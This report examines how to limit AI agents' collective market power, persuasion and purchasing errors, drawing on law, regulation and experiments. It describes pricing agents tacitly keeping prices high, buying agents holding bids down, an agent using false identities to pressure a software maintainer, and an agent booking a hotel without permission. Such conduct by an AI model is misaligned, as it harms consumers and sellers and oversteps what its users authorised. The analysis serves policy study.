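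This suggests using group limits selectively. Shared budgets are easy to justify because they only apply an existing limit to the right person. Restrictions on the number of agents and their communication should be stricter when the agents work for competitors, or could together do irreversible damage, than when one company's agents are preparing a report.

### Separate economies for agents

A more ambitious proposal is to let agents trade mainly with each other in a market of their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls this a "sandbox economy". Its "permeability" is how much the sandbox and the outside economy can affect each other.

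Suppose a group of companies lets its agents trade computing time with one another for credits inside a sandbox. If nobody can exchange the credits for money, a crash in their value does little direct harm to anyone outside. If the companies allow exchanges of up to $10,000 a day, that is the most money that can leave the sandbox that way each day, however much the agents trade.

The paper accepts that a completely sealed economy would have no value to people. Each useful connection is also a route for harm, so the benefits and risks tend to grow together. The paper argues for setting safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too quickly for people to supervise in real time.

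*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic halts for such a market, similar to those on stock exchanges but with other triggers. Software would watch for warning signs such as:

- a rapid increase in transactions between agents;
- one group of agents taking over a resource;
- agents creating new tools unusually quickly;
- unusually large swings in the market.

The software's response would depend on the danger. It might raise transaction costs or limit request rates for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. In a serious case, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what was happening and, if necessary, contained it.

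These halts would work better against a sudden cascade than against quiet coordination. Two agents that keep their prices at 1.79 for months do not cause a burst of transactions or a market swing. A market operator would need a separate check that compares prices with costs, or market shares with those expected under competition, as the governance graph does.

Halts also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. If the companies' agents use the market to get computing time for customer service, a halt could leave customers without help. Someone therefore has to define "non-essential" before the first halt, and each company would have a reason to call its own agents essential.

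### What competition law covers

Competition law usually depends on whether companies made an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but courts allow companies to watch each other and independently charge similar high prices. Two shops whose agents behaved like those in the pricing experiments would therefore probably not break this law. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, since the companies may not know what strategy their software has learned.

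Companies face more legal risk if they share pricing software that draws on their private data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old.

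Using the same software does not by itself break the law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. A language model that several shops use to respond to each other's prices might fit the definition, but the shops would not break this law without such an agreement or coercion.

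Prosecutors have signalled that they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. The speech does not change the law, but it gives companies a reason to test their pricing agents against each other and keep the results.

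In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act also covers buyers who agree on what they will pay, in that case sugar refiners buying beets. If competing refiners' AI agents agreed on a maximum bid, the refiners could face the same charge.

However, joint buying can be legal and often helps small customers. An agent that combines the paper orders of 50 small offices to get a discount does what purchasing cooperatives have long done. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint purchasing is considered unlikely to cause problems if the buyers together hold no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell.

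Buying agents can also hold prices down without an agreement. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Competition should have pushed the bids up to the full value and left almost no profit. When the prompt mentioned the benefit of low bids, each agent kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when it mentioned the benefit of high bids. The seller bears that loss and, with no agreement between the bidders, would have little basis for a claim under the Sherman Act.

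## Limits on agents that persuade

An agent's influence is harder to limit than its spending because influence has no agreed unit, whereas software can compare the amount of a payment with a limit before the money moves. If a gym's agent writes to a member who wants to cancel and she decides to stay, measuring the agent's influence would require knowing what she would have done without the conversation.

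Researchers estimate influence by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, then comparing them with a control group that talked about something else. This gives an average effect in points, not a measure of how far the agent swayed any one person, and an operator can't run a survey around every conversation. A limit of, for example, five points of persuasion per customer therefore could not be enforced.

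### What operators can cap instead

Operators can limit things that may contribute to influence and are easier to observe:

| What to cap | Example for the gym's agent | How an agent could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 200 members a day | Use several accounts |
| Messages per person | Three about a cancellation | Write longer messages |
| Length of contact | Ten minutes, and 60 words a message | Start a new conversation |
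| Personal data | No attendance or health records | Ask the member during the chat |
| Subjects | Membership only | Raise another subject indirectly |
| Claimed identity | Always "the gym's AI agent" | Invent a personal history that suggests a human |

Ordinary code can limit how many people an agent contacts, how many messages it sends, how long a conversation lasts and what data the agent sees. Checking what the agent discusses and who it claims to be depends on the meaning of the text, so a second model has to do it and will make some mistakes. Letting the agent send only wording a person has approved is safer, but makes it much less useful in conversation.

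### What makes a model persuasive

A cap is useful only if it reduces persuasion, and some of these caps would reduce it more than others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, with the models arguing for positions on 707 political issues.

The amount of information mattered most. When the prompt told a model to use facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Personal details about the participant added 0.43 points on average. On this evidence, withholding personal data would barely reduce persuasion, though it may be worthwhile for privacy.

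Limiting the number of messages an agent can send would reduce its persuasiveness more. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, so an agent limited to one message would lose roughly 30% of its effect.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16.0%. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Checking an agent's claims would therefore protect people from false information, but might not make the agent less persuasive.

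The study also gives a reason to doubt that AI companies can enforce limits for everyone. The researchers trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. But the second model was based on GPT-4o, so this method still relied on a large company's product.

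### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, the persuaders argued for UK policies in text chats, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with the control group |
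|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research, and they could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

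The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait as long as a debater would before replying. Its average message fell from 294 words to 55, and its replies took 92 seconds instead of under one. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's effect dropped by 4.2 points, which made it no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

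This is the best evidence that a cap can reduce persuasion, but the capped AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered. An operator could enforce both limits outside the model by cutting off long messages and delaying replies. The researchers instead set the length through the prompt, which the models followed only loosely, and had to adjust it every day.

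The comparison may understate how persuasive people can be, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and some people may be more persuasive face to face. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to actions

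People's opinions predict their actions poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across set-ups, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while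 signing rose mainly among people who already did.

In the fourth experiment with professional persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results weaken the case for relying on a word limit. The limit seems to work by reducing the number of claims an agent makes, but getting people to sign petitions did not depend on information in the same way. Nobody tested the limit on donations or petitions. An operator whose agent asks for money or signatures should therefore measure actual donations and signatures rather than changes in opinion.

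The effects of an action can also outlast the opinion behind it. About four and a half months later, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the first donation. A gym member could likewise change her mind within weeks and still owe a year's fees.

All these participants were paid, and donating or signing a petition required little of them. Outside a survey, many people would ignore the agent or leave after one message, so the number of people it reaches may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

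### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

One experiment involved people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Simon Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

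404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers used AI to post more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities that included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human reviewers were meant to catch harmful or unethical content, but they approved comments that used these identities. Human approval protects outsiders only if the reviewer looks after their interests as well as the principal's.

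The main objection was that the forum's users had not consented. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the forum also banned undisclosed AI and that the researchers contacted its moderators only after collecting their data. The moderators disputed that the experiment was necessary, pointing out in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented.

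The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Testing on a real forum avoids the main weakness of paid surveys, because people can ignore comments that do not interest them. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats the claim that the team's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, but this is weak evidence because the team decided not to publish its results.

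After the experiment, the university gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

An agent can use false identities without a researcher telling it to. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, who refused its request.

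### Contact limits and many accounts

A posting limit on each account would have done little to stop the Reddit experiment. If 24 accounts post 1,000 comments in 120 days, each one posts about once every three days, which is normal for a person.

A message limit, like the ticket shop's limit, has to cover all of one owner's agents together. An honest charity can do this by having its agents share one list of the people they have contacted.

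A dishonest operator will not disclose which accounts it runs, so the platform would have to work out which accounts have the same operator. It could require proof of identity, but this would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including real survivors of sexual assault.

People can also set limits themselves by using their right under EU data protection law to object to direct marketing. The sender then has to stop, however many accounts or agents it uses. This works well against a company that gives its real name, but it is little help to someone on a forum who mistakes an agent for a human member.

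### Whether disclosure reduces persuasion

The most common proposal is to tell people they are dealing with AI. In experiments so far, this has barely changed how persuasive the AI is.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They labelled it as the work of an AI model or a human expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information for most readers.

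Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure in live conversations. Their 1,500 British participants talked to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Only the notice that people saw varied:

| Notice | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
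| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the AI label added little here. A notice stating the purpose roughly halved the effect, and people who saw it argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative.

The longer notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, which said to hide its goal. Readers therefore learned both that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that it was supposed to conceal this. Part of the notice's effect may have come from revealing the concealment. The experiment can't separate the two, so a plain statement of purpose might work less well. Its effect could also weaken as people get used to seeing it.

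A statement of purpose also has to be true, because an operator could describe a sales agent as a "membership adviser". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest making such statements binding and open to audit. An auditor could, for example, compare the statement with the agent's prompt.

An AI label may be worth requiring even if it does not make an argument less persuasive. On r/changemyview, a label would have let people decide whether to talk to a bot. Both disclosure experiments measured persuasion among people who had already agreed to read or chat, so they could not detect this benefit.

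### The rules in force

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Persuading someone to donate £1 would be unlikely to qualify. Software cannot check for significant harm before each message, so in practice regulators can act under the ban, but operators have no numerical limit to enforce.

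The Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but not these duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers must design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

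The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts. For example, a landlord's agent should name the landlord when it negotiates with a tenant. The guidelines are not binding, and people who know whom an agent represents may still not know its goals.

The disclosure duty does not cover systems developed and used only for scientific research, or text that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves. An experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore be exempt, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

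California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that meet users' social needs and excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

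China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 required services to tell users they were talking to AI and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also restricted training on users' conversations and banned emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

| Rule | Caps it uses |
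|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | None; it prohibits certain techniques if they cause serious harm |
| EU disclosure duties | Claimed identity |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Claimed identity; subjects such as suicide; a reminder about length of contact for minors |
| China's rules, as drafted | Claimed identity; personal data; harmful subjects; a reminder about length of contact |

None of these rules limits how many people an agent may contact or how many messages it may send them. The reminders address dependence on a companion more than persuasion. The policy conversations with AI and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and those about donations lasted ten, so a reminder after two or three hours would have come long after they ended. The gym's agent would probably fall outside both the Californian and the Chinese rules because it provides customer service, not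 companionship.

### Lawful speech and welcome persuasion

People have a right to persuade one another, and they do not obviously lose it by using an agent. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because they reduced the amount of political speech. A law that capped how many voters a campaign's agent could contact might fail for the same reason.

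Disclosure requirements are easier to defend, but some are still unconstitutional. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court rejected a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised reached charities. It suggested that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. By analogy, a US law might have less trouble requiring an AI label than a full statement of purpose, although the label does little to reduce persuasion and the statement does more. These constitutional limits apply to governments, so a company can still limit its own agents and a platform can set rules for its users.

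Caps can also get in the way of persuasion that people want. A smoker might ask an agent to talk her out of cigarettes, and a 60-word limit would make the agent less persuasive. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited their AI's messages, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points. Disclosure should be less of a problem for the smoker because she chose the agent's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure changed little when the intent to persuade was already obvious.

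It is harder to decide what a health service should do when it contacts people unprompted, for example to recommend a vaccine. A notice stating the agent's purpose might make it much less persuasive, and fewer people might get vaccinated. In the disclosure experiment, the notice also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. Disclosure might do less harm to a health service that has not told its agent to hide anything, but nobody has tested this. Keeping the purpose secret would be riskier, since people who found out might also distrust the service's other advice.

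The caps should therefore be stricter when an agent makes the first contact, represents someone with a different interest, or asks for money or a signature. They can be looser when the user has chosen the goal and can end the conversation at any time. The smoker could give her agent three months' permission to persuade her about smoking, much as a mandate lets an agent spend money for a limited period.

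The gym's agent needs the stricter limits. It should state that it is an AI whose job is to keep her as a member, and it should stop after a fixed number of messages. The gym should also provide a cancel button that works without any conversation, and let her cancel later if she changes her mind. These measures would protect her even if the agent were more persuasive than expected.

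## Refunds, cancelled trades and bonds after an agent's error

A gym can undo an unwanted renewal by cancelling it and returning the fee. Other mistakes are harder to reverse. If a shop has already shipped the goods or another trader has resold the shares, refunding one person moves the loss to someone else.

Ilan Zerbib, founder of the start-up Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a nice hotel for a trip to Tokyo. According to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*, the agent booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission.

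### One wrong purchase under US law

Suppose an American customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to $150. The agent orders hiking boots for $180, and the shop sends them as ordered. US shops generally don't have to take back goods just because the buyer doesn't want them, and this shop refuses. Whether the customer gets her $180 back then depends mostly on how she paid.

| Payment and claim | What decides it | Who probably bears the loss |
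|---|---|---|
| Debit card: "I didn't authorise this" | Whether she gave the agent the means to pay | The customer |
| Credit card: "I didn't authorise this" | Whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The customer if it did, otherwise usually the shop |
| Credit card: "This isn't what we agreed" | Whether the shop delivered what the agent ordered | The customer if it did, otherwise the shop |
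| Business wire transfer | Whether the bank followed an agreed security procedure | The business if it did |

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A customer normally loses at most $50 from unauthorised transfers if she reports them within two days of discovering them, and at most $500 if she reports them within 60 days. The bank has to prove that she authorised a transfer.

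These protections may not help with the boots. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised only if the person who started it had no actual authority and the customer received no benefit. It also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave an "access device", unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, commentary from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), an access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer. If the customer gave the agent her card details, the purchase may therefore count as authorised even if the agent ignored her instructions.

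Lawyers disagree about how certain this is. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm considers the matter largely settled. It says a customer who shares her payment details with an agent must accept the payments the agent makes, unless she had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from a trade group for US retail banks, treats as unsettled whether authorising an agent counts as handing over an access device. The exclusion refers to a "person", and software is not a person, although a court could apply the exclusion to the company that runs the agent.

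For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not apply if the person using the card has "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for her. A shop could argue that a customer who connects her card to a shopping agent has given it that authority, whatever limits she set in private. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it unclear how the test applies to AI agents. It cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month to let someone else use his account, and the court did not let him claim that the use was unauthorised.

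A credit card customer can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so her claim is weak. If it still succeeds, the card issuer credits her account and the shop bears the loss in practice. The analysis on Mondaq warns that customers who merely dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to claim that the shop failed to deliver as agreed. Large retailers can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

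Card networks go further than the law by promising cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the card issuer pays first but can recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, unless the shop can show that the customer authorised the payment. An honest shop could therefore lose the price of the goods because of an error by another company's software.

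Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised the order. A company whose agent wires $9,000 to the wrong supplier would therefore have to get the money back from that supplier.

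### The error rule for automated sales

The customer might instead argue that she is not bound by the sale. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which most states have adopted but New York has not, recognises contracts made between electronic agents, even if no person reviewed the agents' actions.

Under Section 10 of UETA, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can escape the contract if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. For example, this would apply if she typed 50 pairs instead of 5 and the shop's software charged her without showing a confirmation page. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

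This rule doesn't fit the boots order well, because her own agent made the mistake. A court might treat the agent as her tool and its mistake as hers, but the text does not settle this. Even then, if the shop showed a confirmation page, it would probably have given enough opportunity to correct the order, although only the agent saw the page.

Section 10 also covers errors in transmission when both sides have agreed on a procedure to detect them. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. This could help a customer if the mandate reached the shop in garbled form and the shop skipped the check, but not if the mandate clearly permitted the purchase.

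### Rights in Britain and the EU

A British or EU customer could probably return the boots. Consumers who buy goods online there can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. They get back the price and the standard delivery charge, but may have to pay the return postage. The right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it would not have helped with Zerbib's booking.

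Payment law in both places also lets a customer claim a refund of a card payment, or another payment made through the seller, if her authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected. Her past spending counts as evidence, and she has eight weeks to claim. This rule suits agents unusually well because an agent with general permission to shop often spends an amount its user did not specify. But it only covers unexpected prices, so it would not help if the agent bought $140 boots instead of $140 shoes.

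These rights do not settle what the agent's provider owes. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers, treats liability as unresolved. The association expects the Mills Review, set up by the Financial Conduct Authority, to address this.

### Claims against the agent's provider

The company that supplied the agent is often best placed to prevent a repeat of the error, but a payment dispute normally involves only the customer, her bank and the shop. To recover money from that company, the customer would usually need to bring a separate claim for breach of contract or for a defective product.

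Such claims depend heavily on what the user asked for. The analysis on Mondaq describes a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was obviously required, while the provider could reply that nobody specified one.

The provider's terms may make it harder to bring a claim. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Consumers often have to accept arbitration clauses that prevent them from suing as a group. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims, since the time and legal fees could be worth more than the purchase.

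Records affect all these disputes. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that who pays will often depend on who can prove what happened. Visa now requires agent-payment providers to register, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match it, and keep the records. A signed mandate would make the boots dispute easy to settle, because the shop and the wallet provider could check that $180 exceeded the limit. It would be less useful for the flight, where the faults were not in the instructions.

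### American Express's protection

American Express announced a voluntary answer on 14 April 2026. Under its Agent Purchase Protection, the company would pay for some mistakes itself, whether or not the law required a refund. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set these conditions:

- The customer pays with an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
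- The agent sends the company the customer's purchase intent, which she has authenticated.
- The purchase departs from that intent.
- The customer has first started a return with the shop, where possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. It excludes fraudulent claims and may exclude requests with terms that nobody can verify, such as "best" or "really nice". The customer also keeps her ordinary right to dispute the charge.

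The outcome would therefore depend on how she worded her request:

| Request | What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes, up to $150" | Buys $180 hiking boots | Covered, because both the product and the price are wrong |
| "Running shoes, size 9, up to $150" | Buys size 7, and the shop accepts the return | The shop refunds the price; American Express may cover the return postage |
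| "The best running shoes under $150" | Buys a $140 pair that she dislikes | Probably not covered, because "best" is subjective |
| "Running shoes, up to $150" | Buys $180 boots, but never sent the company her intent | Not covered |

American Express has a commercial reason to make this offer. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, said in Kubinec (2026), *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, that agents would improve and that confident customers would buy more on its network. The company could also remove a registered agent that made many mistakes, which gives the agent's provider a reason to fix them.

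The protection's practical value is still uncertain. American Express describes it as a future benefit, promises full terms later, and reserves the right to change them at any time. The technical specifications for registering agents were also unfinished. The personal-finance publication Kiplinger nevertheless describes American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. A customer would be wise to check whether her agent is covered before relying on the protection.

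### Who should pay

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published voluntary principles for purchases by agents. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* lists the principles' five areas as transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability.

The most important proposal for refunds is that liability should reflect where risks and errors enter a transaction. Six banks have proposed this, the Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). For example, the agent's provider would pay if the agent misread a request for running shoes, and the shop would pay if it sent the wrong box. The banks also want every company involved to help resolve the dispute.

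To make this possible, the banks propose a record that others can audit. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), it would show what the customer asked for, what authority she granted, and what happened before and after payment. The record would help locate the error but would also contain a lot of personal information, so the banks want each company to receive only the data it needs.

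The principle is sensible, although it also suits banks, which rarely cause an agent's mistakes but receive the complaints. The principle would be hard to apply when several small errors combine, for example when a customer gives a vague instruction, the agent interprets it badly, and the shop describes the product misleadingly. The banks plan a further paper on how to apply the principles.

Others would divide responsibility according to what the customer's mandate says. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, argued at an Indian conference in October that a customer could be responsible if she did not specify suitable safeguards. If the agent exceeded a clear mandate, the regulated company responsible for it could pay (reported by Lukka (2026) in *BFSI Summit*). This approach would be fairly easy to administer but could leave customers paying for mistakes they did not think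 to forbid, such as the one-hour connection.

At a banking conference in November, a senior New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney also warned that terms of service might not fully protect providers, because customers could bring product-liability claims (Hill, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*, 2026). The warning does not settle the law, but it gives providers a reason not to rely entirely on their terms.

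Federal officials have not agreed on a rule for who is liable when an agent makes an error. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI creators should be liable for what they build. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, later declined to say who should pay for an unauthorised transfer. Some banks are holding customers responsible if they give agents access to their accounts. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, thinks agents should not have that access yet.

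Making the provider pay would give it a strong reason to improve its agent, and the provider could spread the cost over all its users. The main objection is that customers might write careless instructions or falsely claim they had wanted something else. A signed record of the instructions reduces the second problem. Charging customers a modest share of the loss, such as the return postage, could discourage carelessness without making them pay for the whole purchase.

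### Cancelling trades

Stock exchanges face the same choice when a trader makes a mistake, but they judge the trade by its price rather than by what the trader intended. A broker can ask a US exchange to review a trade as "clearly erroneous", normally within 30 minutes of the trade. Officials compare the trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the error. If the difference is large enough, they can cancel the trade for both sides.

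| Reference price | Minimum difference in regular hours | Minimum difference in early or late trading |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

During regular hours, price bands prevent most trades that would once have needed cancelling, and exchanges generally let trades within the bands stand. The test matters more in the evening, when the bands do not apply. If an agent pays $43 for a $40 share in the evening, which is 7.5% too much, the trade stands. If it pays $45, which is 12.5% too much, the exchange could cancel the trade.

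If an agent buys the wrong company's shares at their normal price, the trade is not cancelled or refunded, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The largest test of cancelling trades came on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges and FINRA cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the reference price. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, counted more than 20,000 such trades in over 300 securities.

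The cut-off could leave people with losses whether or not their trades were cancelled. If a share's reference price was $40, a sale at $16 was exactly 60% below it, so the seller got the share back. Someone who sold at $17 got nothing back and lost $23. A buyer who bought at $15 and resold at $35 could also lose, because only her purchase was cancelled. She still had to deliver a share she no longer owned, and buying one at $40 would cost her $5 more than she had received.

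Many traders complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold after the event and not explained how. This uncertainty can make a crash worse, because traders hesitate to buy if they don't know whether their purchases will be cancelled. Later in 2010, the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds for single stocks and a 30% threshold for events that affected 20 or more stocks.

The exchanges applied this second threshold after Knight Capital's router failed in 2012. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. Knight's mistaken trades were in 154 stocks, so most of them stood and the company bore the loss.

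The argument for leaving Knight with the loss is that cancelling trades gives firms less reason to test their software. If exchanges had cancelled every mistaken trade, Knight would have escaped most of the cost of its poor testing. Traders who had dealt with Knight at reasonable prices would also have lost sales they were relying on.

The argument for cancelling some trades is that the people who lose money have not always been careless. In 2010, many investors had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell, and those instructions were carried out at absurdly low prices. Cancelling only the trades beyond a fixed price threshold protects these investors from the worst prices but leaves smaller losses in place. With a fixed threshold, everyone also knows in advance which trades may be cancelled.

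This suggests that exchanges should cancel AI agents' trades only rarely and under predictable rules. The owner of a faulty agent should normally bear its losses, as Knight did. Otherwise, an owner could keep the profits from a reckless agent and ask the exchange to cancel the trades that lost money.

### Bonds that pay for leftover damage

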